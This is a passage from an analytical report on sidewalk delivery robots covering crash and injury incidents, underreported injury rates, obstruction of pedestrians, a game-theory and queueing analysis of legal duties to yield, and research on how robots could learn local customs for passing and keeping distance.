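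The incident with the most casualties occurred in Tallinn, Estonia, at around 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, when a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the bus company said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports nine injuries.

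Starship blamed the robot's misreading of the signal on the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The bus company alleged the robot left before the police arrived, but Starship said its data showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The robot touched none of the injured passengers, so a count of collisions between robots and people would leave them out.

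### Two broken bus shelters

Two similar bus shelter crashes in Chicago in March 2026 had different causes. On March 22, a Serve robot drove through a glass panel in the West Town neighborhood. In a news story that the GRASP Lab reposted, Serve's Ali Kashani said three sensors that normally back one another up had all failed at once. Two days later, a Coco robot broke a shelter about two miles away. Coco's Carl Hansen said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to go through the shelter to get around a post.

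The companies therefore chose different remedies. Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters and changed how its software interprets glass, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Coco told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, even if the way looks clear. A human always watches Coco's robots, but this supervision didn't prevent the second crash and probably helped cause it.

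Nobody was hurt in either crash, so both count as property damage, although people sit behind that glass. The companies were responsible for the repair costs. Other damage is harder to tally. The Korea Daily's *Troublesome delivery robots damage gardens, snarl streets* describes robots in Los Angeles that hit homes and motorcycles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has only a few entries for Serve, including a low-speed collision with a Waymo robotaxi in West Hollywood in December 2024.

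### What the operators claim

Operators' safety claims usually leave out either the number of injuries or the definition of an incident. After the West Town crash, Serve described its record as "hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a single serious incident", but didn't define "serious". By then a man had needed stitches after tripping over one of its robots, and Mark Chaney's mobility scooter had hit another in West Hollywood. Serve must not have counted these incidents as serious, or must have attributed them to something other than its robots.

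Coco's figure is more precise but narrower. Hansen said that in more than a million miles of deliveries, no Coco robot had previously "collided with a structure like this". The claim covers only bus shelters and similar structures, not how many people the robots had hit or tripped in those miles.

Avride's website described collisions with people and obstacles as "out of the question", according to the Miami Herald. The company was facing Shannon's claim at the time, and it has no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

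### How injuries go uncounted

In the spring of 2026, an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia, then came at her "once or twice more". She had only a scratch but wanted somebody to record the incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) describes the ten or so phone calls she made, which took half a day. Nobody on Uber's support line seemed to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the parking authority, which doesn't regulate them.

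Pennsylvania requires operators to notify the state transportation department of an incident within 24 hours, and Avride did so. The department said this was the first incident officially reported in the state, more than five years after Pennsylvania legalized the robots. At the federal level, the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested that the newspaper ask the highway safety agency, which replied that sidewalk robots aren't motor vehicles and referred it to state and local authorities. New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center lists inconsistent incident reporting among the main gaps in government oversight of the robots.

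Chicago requires operators to report injuries, but they can only report the ones they know about. A Serve representative said that the man who needed stitches "simply walked away" with "no visible marks". The company later processed a claim for him. If he had not come forward, the encounter would probably have been recorded as harmless.

### An injury rate for Chicago

Chicago has the most usable public figures. Coco and Serve logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles there in 2025, according to Government Technology, and reported "just a handful" of safety incidents. In the only publicly known injury that needed medical treatment, a man fell over a Serve robot.

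One injury in 30,000 miles is about 33 injuries per million miles. If only a tenth of injuries become known, the true number was 10, and the rate rises to about 333 per million miles, or one every 3,000 miles.

A rate based on a single event is also very uncertain, because chance could easily have produced none or three. The last column of the table gives the 95 percent confidence interval, assuming injuries occur independently and at a steady rate.

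| Share of injuries reported | Estimated injuries in 2025 | Injuries per million miles | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 33 | 1 to 190 |
| Half | 2 | 67 | 2 to 370 |
| One in ten | 10 | 333 | 8 to 1,860 |

By February 2024, robots in West Hollywood had made more than 31,000 deliveries averaging 0.74 miles, and city staff knew of no safety incidents (WEHOonline 2024). That is about 23,000 miles without a known injury, which allows a rough check against Chicago's rate. At that rate, 0.8 injuries would be expected, so zero is unsurprising. But zero doesn't rule out a rate several times higher, and the city required a human to accompany each robot for part of that period.

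There is no available count of injuries over a much longer distance that also defines an injury. Coco must have at least a partial count for its million miles. At Chicago's rate, there would be about 33 injuries over that distance, enough to narrow the range greatly.

Los Angeles could also calculate an injury rate from the collision and distance reports its permits already require, if it asked how many collisions hurt someone. The Los Angeles City Council's Transportation Committee (2025) took up a motion to assess the program in October.

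### Robots compared with cars and bicycles

Kashani argues that robots make cities safer because each robot trip replaces a car trip. Serve told Axios that cars handle about 90 percent of deliveries on the final leg to the customer. Kashani's argument is plausible because a robot hits with far less energy than a car does.

Testing the claim would require injury rates per delivery for each kind of vehicle in the same city. No such figures for couriers' cars, bicycles or scooters appear to be public. Injury rates per mile exist for cars in general, but comparing the two by the mile would make robots look worse than they are as a way to deliver a meal. A courier's car may travel several miles with two or three orders on board, while a robot typically travels less than a mile with one order, nearly all of it among pedestrians.

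Chicago's one known injury works out to about one per 40,000 deliveries, assuming that trips there are as long as West Hollywood's and that the mileage includes only trips to customers. If only a tenth of injuries become known, the rate is about one per 4,000. Both rates are higher if the mileage also includes empty return trips, because the same mileage then represents fewer deliveries.

### Complaints and blocked sidewalks

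Chicago added a category for delivery robots to its 311 complaint system in December 2025. Popular Science attributed the change to how common incidents had become. No count from that system appears to be public. The available number comes from Josh Robertson's petition, which has a field for describing incidents. The petition had collected more than 350 reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios, and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

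The number of complaints depends heavily on how people can file them. West Hollywood's program had received seven by February 2024, or one for every 3,300 miles of deliveries. Robertson's first 350 reports work out to one for every 86 miles that robots drove in Chicago in 2025, nearly 40 times West Hollywood's rate. Chicago's sidewalks may be more crowded, but a difference that large probably has more to do with Robertson's form. It reaches people who are already annoyed, nobody verifies the entries, and several people can report the same robot. In West Hollywood, a resident had to care enough to find the right city office.

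CBS News found that the most common theme in the reports was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some reports came from people who use wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. A restaurant worker in Lincoln Park described several robots waiting outside for orders and taking up much of the sidewalk (ABC7 Chicago, *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*).

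Problems like these grow with the size of the fleet. Participants in the Kiwibot pilots reported no significant conflicts with pedestrians, but each city had fewer than ten robots (Streetsblog California, 2022). In a larger fleet, several robots can also fail at once. On August 31, 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk in Chicago (ABC7 Chicago, *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). According to ABC7 Los Angeles, Coco said that an error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. A pedestrian might easily have walked around a single misrouted robot.

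### Whether obstruction is the larger cost

Obstruction is certainly more common than injury, but most of it is trivial. If a robot in Chicago got in somebody's way once per mile and delayed that person by ten seconds, the delays would total about 83 hours over 30,000 miles, but few people would remember them the next day. One man's trip to urgent care is arguably worse than all those delays combined, and ten trips almost certainly are.

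Obstruction is more serious for people who can't step around a robot. If they make up one in a thousand encounters in which a robot obstructs someone, about 30 people a year have to wait, turn back or go into the road. Both that share and the total number of encounters are guesses, but unless they are much too high, such cases are more common than injuries. Some are also dangerous, as when a robot on a curb ramp left Emily Ackerman in the street as the light changed. The Korea Daily also reports that robots in Los Angeles have blocked fire engines.

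Robots therefore probably do more harm by obstructing people than by injuring them. An injury count would leave out all 30 of those pedestrians except any who fell or were hit by a car.

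## Whether a robot that always yields can work

A delivery robot that always lets everybody else go first may lose only a few seconds per trip on a quiet sidewalk, but on a crowded one it can be stuck at the edge of the crowd for minutes, where it also gets in people's way.

### Two parties at a narrow gap

Suppose a robot and a woman on foot reach a gap between a wall and a tree at the same moment, and only one of them can fit through at a time. Each can go or wait. If both go, they collide and each loses 5. If both wait, each loses 2 in time and confusion. If only one waits, that one loses 1 and the other loses nothing. The numbers are invented, but their ranking is realistic.

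| | Woman goes | Woman waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | Robot −5, woman −5 | Robot 0, woman −1 |
| **Robot waits** | Robot −1, woman 0 | Robot −2, woman −2 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither party gains by changing only its own choice. In one, the woman goes and the robot waits, and in the other, the robot goes and the woman waits.

There is also a mixed outcome, in which each party is unpredictable. If the robot goes with probability p, the woman loses 5p on average by going. If she waits, she loses 1 when the robot goes and 2 when it doesn't, which averages 2 − p. The two losses are equal when p is 1/3, and the same calculation applies to the robot. If each goes a third of the time, they collide in one encounter in nine and both wait in four out of nine. Each then loses 1.67 on average, more than the 1 that the robot would lose by always waiting.

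A legal rule selects one of the stable outcomes. If robots must yield, the woman goes, and even the robot does better than in the mixed outcome. A rule that pedestrians must yield, or that whoever arrives first goes first, would keep the total loss just as low, but the rules differ in who bears it. Under the usual American clause, the operator loses delivery time, and people on foot and in wheelchairs lose nothing.

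That holds only if the woman believes that the robot will wait. By the same arithmetic, she should go only if she thinks the chance that the robot will go is below one in three. If she is frail and would lose 20 in a collision, the chance has to be below one in ten. So a robot can obey the law every time and a cautious person may still wait, in which case both lose 2.

With practice, people settle into either going first or yielding to the robot. In a doorway experiment in *AToM* (2025), ten people who had never dealt with the robot met it 20 times each. One always went first after the fifth round. Another went first for a while, then gave way to the robot after round 15. The robot moved more efficiently once each person had become consistent. Strangers on a sidewalk don't get 20 rounds to settle into a pattern, which is a good argument for having a rule.

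### How long a robot waits for a gap in a crowd

The loss of 1 assumes that the robot waits for one person. On a busy sidewalk, somebody else is right behind her.

Suppose a robot has to cross a stream of walkers between a restaurant door and the curb, and needs a clear gap of T seconds to do it. People come past at random, at an average rate of r per second, and nobody slows down or makes room. The chance that any one gap lasts at least T seconds is e^(−rT), so on average the robot has to let e^(rT) − 1 gaps go by that are too short. Those gaps last 1/r − T/(e^(rT) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives:

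mean wait = (e^(rT) − rT − 1) / r

| People per hour | r (per second) | Chance that a gap lasts 5 seconds | Mean wait, 5-second gap | Mean wait, 2.5-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.1 | 61% | 1.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1,800 | 0.5 | 8% | 17 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 3,600 | 1 | 0.7% | 142 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 4,500 | 1.25 | 0.2% | 409 seconds | 15 seconds |

Doubling the crowd from 1,800 to 3,600 people an hour makes the wait eight times as long for a robot that always yields. A robot that met five crowds of the larger size on one trip would wait about 12 minutes in total, which is most of the delivery window for hot food.

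These are realistic crowds. The average site in the Arizona campus study had about 400 pedestrians an hour, and the wait there would be under two seconds. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong and Simoni, 2026) simulates flows of 1,500 to 4,500 people an hour on sidewalks 3 m (10 feet) wide. Those flows correspond roughly to the three best grades on the scale US engineers use for walkway crowding, so even the highest is well short of a crush.

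The formula overstates the wait, mainly because real pedestrians make room for the robot. People also walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps. And a robot driving along the sidewalk, rather than across it, needs only the strip in front of it to be clear. If that strip is a third of the width and carries a third of the people, the wait at 4,500 people an hour falls from nearly seven minutes to 12 seconds.

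The operator can partly control the gap T, because a faster robot crosses the stream sooner. At half the speed, the robot needs twice the gap, and at 3,600 people an hour its wait rises from 9 seconds to 142. A low speed limit therefore makes strict yielding much harder. People may also want more space around some machines than others. DFG's *Interaction Spaces Between Human and Mobile Autonomous Systems*, a German project of five experiments, found that a robot's size and speed both affected the distance at which people became uncomfortable.

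A slow robot can cause problems even when it isn't waiting to cross. In a four-week street test described in *Pedestrian - Robot Collaboration in Urban Unstructured Environment*, low robot speeds caused congestion and high speeds caused stress. Tan and Guan, in *Under What Conditions Does Dedicated Space for Sidewalk Delivery Robots Outperform Shared*, used the Arizona data to simulate a 50 m stretch of sidewalk. A speed limit of 1 m per second (about 2 mph), with no other rules, raised the number of close encounters by 21 percent because each robot spent 50 seconds on the stretch instead of 28.

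In the same simulation, mandatory yielding cut close encounters by 29 percent. This is not strong support for the rule, because the reduction follows largely from Tan and Guan's assumption that yielding adds 1 to 2.5 seconds of separation to every encounter, with perfect compliance.

### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists ran into the same difficulty in their planning software. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) report that once a robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

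Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of each walker's movements wouldn't keep a robot from getting stuck in a crowd. The further ahead the software forecasts a walker's position, the larger the area where he might be, and in a crowd those areas soon cover the whole sidewalk. But they argued that this uncertainty had little to do with the problem.

Suppose four people walk side by side towards a robot 0.6 m wide, with gaps of 0.4 m between them. A perfect forecast of their current paths shows no gap wide enough for the robot. But if a person were coming the other way instead, the two in the middle would move apart a little and that person would turn their shoulders to get through. The forecast fails because it treats the walkers' paths as fixed, when they depend on what the robot does. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that a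 robot without a model of cooperation would take highly evasive action instead of fitting in with the people around it, even if it knew everyone's exact path.

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people around it together. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a probability distribution over the whole path that each person might take. It then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two parties come too close. In the most likely combination, everybody usually adjusts slightly, and the robot follows its own path from that combination. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, extended the method to people with several possible destinations and ran 488 trials in dense crowds to test whether cooperation improved navigation. Their later journal article, *Robot navigation in dense human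 crowds*, still argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation.

Tong and Simoni's simulation gives a sense of what cooperation is worth. Their robots and pedestrians steer away from one another, and nobody has priority. At about 4,500 people an hour, with obstacles on the path, a robot on the shortest route took 60 percent longer than on an empty sidewalk. That is a nuisance, but nothing like a seven-minute wait. (The comparison is rough, because these robots mostly travel along the stream.)

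However, the remedy is hard to reconcile with a duty to yield, because a robot that heads for a 0.4 m gap that will probably open is relying on pedestrians to make way. Pedestrians often do this to each other, but they owe each other equal consideration, while the robot is supposed to have lower priority. The robot has arguably yielded if it slows early and goes through only when people have already drifted apart, but if they move because it keeps coming, they have yielded to it.

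Some later work avoids relying on pedestrians. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where nearby people are heading and marks out a zone where the robot would either freeze or get in their way. The robot then changes course early enough to avoid that zone. In difficult tests, in simulation and with real robots indoors, this cut freezing by more than 80 percent. This approach fits a duty to yield much better, since the robot does the moving. But the robot needs room to move, and there is little on a 1.5 m sidewalk between a wall and a row of parked cars.

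### Do people let a robot go first?

Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, reports two doorway experiments from Simon Fraser University in Canada, with 20 people in each. Participants carried a form from a small room to a box in a larger one while a robot 0.74 m tall drove the other way, and then both went back. Whoever started in the small room was closer to the door, so the participant had the better claim to go first on the way out and the robot had it on the way back. Each person did five rounds and didn't know during the first that the study was about the doorway.

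In the first experiment, the robot stopped when it met somebody and backed up 15 cm. It waited 2 seconds before trying again if it had the better claim to go first, and 8 seconds if it didn't. Participants let the robot go first on 51 percent of return trips in the three rounds where they could react freely. Across the whole experiment, return trips took 14.3 seconds when people respected the robot's turn and 19.6 seconds when they didn't.

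The five-second difference doesn't measure how much always yielding would delay a robot, because this robot tried to go through the doorway first, met somebody who wouldn't move, and had to back out. A robot that had planned to wait from the start would have avoided at least some of that delay.

For the second experiment, Thomas made the robot commit earlier. It pulled over well before the door if the participant was going to get there first, and otherwise sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 m per second. Lights and chirps signaled each change. People now let the robot go first 65 percent of the time, but with so few participants the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

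Their opinions also became more divided. Three participants thought that a robot should never have right of way, up from one in the first experiment. Some of the most negative comments came from people who had given way and felt that the robot had forced them to. Visibly speeding up can work because it commits the robot to going, and the other party's best reply in the game above is then to wait.

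A robot can sometimes get priority by asking for it. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) put 335 people in an online scenario with a humanoid delivery robot, an elevator too small to share, and some time pressure. A text beforehand led participants to expect either a submissive robot or an assertive one. The robot then asked or ordered them to let it go first, and either entered the elevator or waited for the next ride. Participants were less accepting of a robot that gave an order or went in first. Most let an assertive robot go first when it asked politely, but only if the text had led them to expect an assertive robot.

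Babel and colleagues note that most people currently expect robots to be submissive, so that favorable condition is uncommon outside the experiment. They suggest that the public might need to learn to see some robots as equals, such as one carrying urgent medication. The case for equal treatment is weaker when a robot is delivering a meal.

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* recommends that robots in public places explain their goal or show how cooperating would help, and advises against commands, threats and deliberate annoyance. The recorded message on the Seoul robots ("Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass") combines an explanation with a command, and their horn is probably an annoyance.

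A good share of people will let a robot go first if it has clearly arrived first, or if it asks politely and they were expecting it to. A minority won't, and pressing them makes it worse. The doorway participants were mostly students and the elevator encounter was on a screen, so neither experiment is much of a guide to how a wheelchair user would react on a narrow sidewalk, where giving way is far harder for her than for a student.

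### Showing that the robot is waiting

A robot that always yields still has to make its yielding obvious, or the encounter ends with both parties standing still. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people silent videos of a robot arriving at a doorway. It signaled in one of five ways:

- stopping abruptly
- slowing down before it stopped
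- stopping and then backing up 10 cm
- stopping and turning away from the door
- stopping and making two small turns towards the door, like a person waving somebody through.

All five signals meant "after you", though the instructions didn't reveal this. Viewers found backing up the most trustworthy signal, and 85 percent understood it, the highest share of the five. Only 75 percent understood the abrupt stop, which left viewers the least sure of their answer. Because the robot yielded in every video, anybody who assumed that robots give way would have got every answer right. The comparison between signals is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

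*Back-off* (2021) supports the same conclusion. It tested 78 people in real encounters at a bottleneck with a robot that either stopped and waited or backed off. By the second encounter, people got through more efficiently when the robot made a short backward movement than when it only stopped. By the third, they lost little time whichever it did. A clear signal therefore matters most to people who are new to the robot. After that, much of the benefit comes from the robot behaving consistently.

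People may understand a robot more easily when it moves aside than when it stops. Kaiser (2023) had 29 volunteers approach a bottleneck, either alongside a robot or from the opposite end. According to Hetherington and colleagues' summary of the results, stopping early and moving aside both made the robot's behavior easier to read, but moving aside was clearer.

These signals may not transfer well to a small delivery robot. The machine in the doorway videos stood 1.73 m tall, including its sensor tower. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (Reinhardt and Bengler, 2021) links the backward movement that people expect to the robot's size and the viewer's perspective. A person looking down at a knee-high box could easily miss a 10 cm movement. Even if the person notices it, a movement that small doesn't clear the path for a wheelchair.

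Sometimes the person yields first. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a test in which a person stops and waves the robot on. A robot that took "always yield" literally would stay put, and both would keep waiting. A workable rule has to let the robot accept the offer, which takes nothing from the pedestrian. The robot also has to recognize a wave, or at least try moving slowly if nobody has moved for a few seconds.

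### Which remedies fit a duty to yield?

Going around the crowd is the easiest remedy to reconcile with the law, because it prevents the encounter. Tong and Simoni modeled part of central Stockholm, with 99 stretches of sidewalk and crossing, under 2,016 combinations of crowds and obstacles. Of 500 pairs of starting points and destinations, only five had the same fastest route under every combination. They then compared the ordinary shortest route with routes chosen to perform well even in bad conditions.

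The savings were small. In the worst conditions, the shortest route took 29 percent longer than on an empty sidewalk, and the best alternative method reduced that to 25 percent. On a ten-minute trip, that saves about 25 seconds. Cautious robots gained the most, improving by up to 7.4 percent in the worst conditions, compared with 0.6 percent for aggressive ones. A robot that always yields would therefore probably benefit more than average, but nobody simulated one. A detour also can't help when the customer lives on the crowded street.

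Avoiding busy hours is just as lawful and, by the waiting formula, much more effective. A robot that crosses a stream of 1,800 people an hour instead of 3,600 saves two minutes per crossing. This works for groceries and parcels, which can often wait until mid-afternoon, but works poorly for restaurant meals, which people order when they want to eat.

A separate lane would remove much of the conflict. In Tan and Guan's simulation, a painted robot lane 0.8 m wide performed best in a third of the scenarios, mainly on sidewalks wider than 3.6 m with many robots. People can already get past a robot on sidewalks that wide. On a 1.8 m sidewalk, the lane would leave pedestrians one meter.

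Every version of the duty to yield allows a robot to back away, and under Japan's stricter rule that may be the only way to comply on a narrow path. The robot must also sense what is behind it, as the injury to the parking attendant in Tempe showed.

Whether a signal complies with the duty to yield depends on its message. A light or movement that means "after you" supports the duty, but engineers also use signals to get people to move. In *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), a robot in a hallway used gaze or lights to show which way it was going, and the experimenters timed the signals so that participants could get out of its way. A robot that used signals this way on a Florida sidewalk would be relying on pedestrians to yield.

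It is probably lawful for a robot to ask a pedestrian politely to let it pass, if it waits regardless of the answer. Asking while it keeps rolling forward is harder to defend, because the pedestrian has no real choice.

The remaining option is limited assertiveness, in which the robot goes first when it arrives first. Florida's clause has no exception for a robot that arrives first. If courts interpret "yield" as Kentucky's traffic code uses it, as a duty that arises only when two parties risk colliding, a robot may drive through a gap if it will be clear before anyone gets near. It would not be allowed to speed up to beat a pedestrian to the gap, as the robot in Thomas's second experiment did at the doorway. Virginia's wording, which lets a robot either yield or avoid unreasonable interference, gives an operator more room to argue that going first is legal.

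A legislature could go further and let robots take their turn on crowded sidewalks, with absolute priority for anyone using a wheelchair, a cane or a guide dog. The software would then have to recognize those people reliably at a distance and in a crowd, the task for which it has the least training. If it missed someone, the consequences would fall on a person the exception was meant to protect.

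## How a robot could learn the yielding customs of a place

A law can set who goes first on a sidewalk, but people usually rely on custom for which side to pass on, how much room to leave, and who moves over when nobody has to. Researchers in social navigation, the branch of robotics that studies how robots can move among people in ways they find safe and acceptable, have had good results teaching robots which side to pass on. Teaching them who should yield is harder, because what people do around robots often differs from what the law requires.

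### How customs differ

The best evidence concerns which side people keep to when they pass each other. Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda tracked pedestrians with laser sensors for about six hours in an underground passage in Osaka for *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density* (2012). People kept to the left and overtook on the right, as Japanese drivers do. In continental Europe, streams of walkers reportedly form on the right.

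People in countries that drive on the left do not simply mirror the walking habits of people in countries that drive on the right. In *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking*, Thomas, Churches and colleagues (2017) asked 36 Australians and 34 Swiss to walk through the middle of an opening like a doorway. The Swiss, who drive on the right, drifted to the right, while the Australians, who drive on the left, showed no significant drift to the right. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people have a slight natural pull to the right, which driving on the right strengthens and driving on the left weakens.

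Personal distance also varies between countries, though the evidence is less directly relevant to sidewalks. *Proximity and gaze influences facial temperature* describes an older experiment in which people from five countries placed a doll at the distance they would normally keep from somebody. Scots put it furthest away and Greeks nearest.

Who yields to whom depends partly on the person. *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* reports observations of 1,018 pedestrians as they met the experimenters' helpers on a busy shopping street. It estimates that 54 percent of people would step aside for a man 170 cm tall and 84 percent for a man 200 cm tall. These figures show that custom favors some people over others, though they come from one street and so don't show a difference between cultures.

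Some habits are so automatic that few people could list them. *Invisible walls* (2026) reports experiments with pairs of actors on a university campus. Passers-by used the actors' gaze, speech and distance from each other to judge whether the two were together, and changed their paths accordingly. Pedestrians looking at their phones had about twice the odds of intruding on the pair.

It is less clear how much people mind when a robot gets a custom wrong. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* found that participants who rated a robot's paths seldom mentioned traffic rules or the customary side. But all the participants were Japanese and the study didn't test mirrored versions of the corridors, so its results can't separate a preference for a side from a preference for a particular path.

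### Written rules attached to a map

The simplest approach is to store customs as settings on the robot's map, such as "keep left in Osaka" or "leave a meter beside this market". Anyone can read the settings, and an operator can correct a mistake without retraining anything.

This works best for the passing side, which a single number can describe. In Zanlungo and colleagues' model, a simulated pedestrian rotates an oncoming walker's direction by a small angle before predicting where that walker will go. For Japan, the rotation makes the pedestrian expect the walker to move to the walker's own left, so the pedestrian also moves left. The same expectation leads the pedestrian to overtake on the right. Reversing the angle gives the European custom. In the better of the two models they tested, the rotation cut the mismatch with the Osaka data from 0.059 to 0.032 on their scoring scale.

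Written rules fail in situations their author didn't imagine. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot and a person meeting at a narrow doorway. One version of the robot had a sensible written rule to go back to its starting point and wait if both were stuck. But in two of the 13 test cases, the starting point was in the person's way, so the robot never let them through.

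A programmer could fix that case easily enough, but it is much harder to write down everything else that local people do without thinking, such as how they tell that two people standing apart are having a conversation.

### From demonstrations to a cost function

*Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that people find it difficult to specify good manners as a formula but fairly easy to demonstrate them. Inverse reinforcement learning makes use of this by starting with recorded behavior and searching for the rewards, or equivalently the costs, that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behavior that earns it.

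The most common version works like this:

1. Record people walking through a place, or a person steering a robot through it.
2. Describe each path by measurable features, such as its length and how close it comes to other people.
3. Give each feature a weight. The cost C of a path is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
4. Assume that people usually choose cheap paths but not always, so that the probability of a path is proportional to e^(−C).
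5. Compare the paths that these weights predict with the recorded ones. If the predicted paths come too close to people, raise the weight on closeness.
6. Repeat until the averages match, then give the weights to the robot's planner.

Suppose two paths lead past a man at a bus stop. The direct one is 10 meters long and brushes past him, while the detour is 11 meters long and leaves him plenty of room. Let each meter carry a penalty of 1 and brushing past him an unknown penalty k. If 90 percent of recorded walkers take the detour, it is nine times as likely as the direct path, so e^(10 + k − 11) = 9 and k = 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2. People behave as if brushing past him were as bad as walking about 3.2 extra meters. A planner with that penalty will take the detour here but brush past him if the only alternative is a 20-meter loop.

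A designer still has to choose which features the method uses. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) argues that this only moves the designer's assumptions from the rewards to the features. If no feature records whether two people are talking, for example, the robot can't learn to go around them.

Kathuria and colleagues reduced this problem by using a neural network to compute the costs from an overhead picture, the recent paths of the robot and the person, and the robot's goal. They trained it on only 15 demonstrations, supplemented with artificial variations. The network assigned a cost to each 10 cm square around the doorway and updated the costs as the person moved.

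The robot learned to wait to one side until the person had come through the doorway. It succeeded in about 92 percent of runs, compared with about 82 percent for the robot with the written rule. The robot with the written rule tried the doorway first and backed off only after blocking it, which delayed the person by about 20 extra seconds when the robot and the person got stuck.

These results come from one simulated doorway with one simulated person, who never backed off. The demonstrators also knew that the person had priority. Kathuria and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on good demonstrations, and that "good" is hard to measure.

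### A reward term for keeping right or left

A designer who already knows which side people pass on in a place can build that into the robot's training. Chen, Everett and colleagues did this in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They reasoned that it is hard to specify exactly how people pass each other but easy to specify what counts as a violation.

Chen and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for reaching a goal and penalized them for colliding or coming too close. They then added a small penalty for being on the wrong side. To teach passing on the right, they applied this penalty whenever an oncoming agent was 1 to 4 meters ahead and up to 2 meters to the robot's right. The robot could avoid it by moving right, which put the other agent on its left. They defined similar penalty zones for overtaking and crossing. Swapping left and right in the definitions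 taught the robots the opposite custom.

In tests with two agents, robots trained to keep right or left passed on the side they were trained to use 98 percent of the time. With four agents, the figure fell to 88 percent for robots trained to keep right and 83 percent for those trained to keep left. The robots sometimes broke the custom because keeping it would have meant a longer path. A larger penalty for breaking it would have made them follow it more strictly.

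In the two-agent tests, robots trained without the penalty passed on the right 90 percent of the time but also tended to overtake on the right, a combination that matches neither custom. A robot trained only to be efficient can therefore develop consistent habits that don't match the customs of any city.

Chen and colleagues also ran the keep-right version on a real vehicle in a busy university building. It drove to ten destinations at walking speed. About ten people a minute came within 2 meters of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. This is good evidence that the penalty works in practice, though only for a custom the designers already knew.

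### What the ACME recordings contain

If designers don't know a place's customs, the robot has to learn them from recordings, and until recently most recordings came from a single country. The broadest collection so far appeared in *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). Eight teams in five countries contributed 29.35 hours of data from seven robots and 43.5 hours of overhead video, with about 72,000 hand-checked pedestrian paths.

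| Country | Sites | Robots | Hours from robots | Hours of overhead video | Side on which people passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | Small four-legged robot | 6.5 | 10.0 | Left, but less clearly in narrow corridors |
| Japan | 2 | Suitcase-shaped robots | 8.9 | 16.2 | Left at the museum, but less clearly in narrow corridors |
| United States | 3 | Suitcase-shaped robot, rover, service robot | 8.2 | 10.1 | Right |
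| Germany | 1 | Small four-legged robot | 2.4 | 7.3 | Right |
| Spain | 1 | Service robot | 3.3 | None | Not measured |

People controlled all the robots, either remotely or by walking with them. Seven sites were university campuses and the eighth was a science museum in Japan, so the data cover few of the people and obstacles found on an ordinary shopping street.

Countries differed most clearly in the side on which people passed each other, which generally matched the side on which they drive. This preference was weaker in the crowded Asian locations, partly because people followed one another in lines. Personal distance varied less than the doll experiment suggests. In open spaces, people kept similar distances in front of them everywhere, though slightly more in the United States and slightly less in Germany. They accepted less room at their sides in corridors, an effect of the building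 rather than the culture.

Walking speeds also differed, but museum visitors stop to look at exhibits and students hurry between classes. Most countries had only one or two sites, so it's hard to separate national customs from how people use a particular building.

Marpally and colleagues tested five forecasting models trained on ETH and UCY, two sets of pedestrian recordings that are older and much smaller than ACME. They gave each model 3.2 seconds of a person's path, had it produce 20 predictions for the next 4.8 seconds, and scored only the best one. The newest model, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.21 meters on the older recordings and 0.31 meters on ACME. When the researchers left out people who were standing still, who are easy to predict, the error on ACME rose to 0.54 meters. By the end of the 4.8 seconds, the best prediction was off by 1.06 meters, enough to place a person on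 the wrong side of the robot.

Models trained in one set of places did considerably worse in another. But Marpally and colleagues didn't train a model in one ACME country and test it in another, which would directly test whether customs transfer. The extra error could come from differences in buildings, crowds or camera angles as well as culture.

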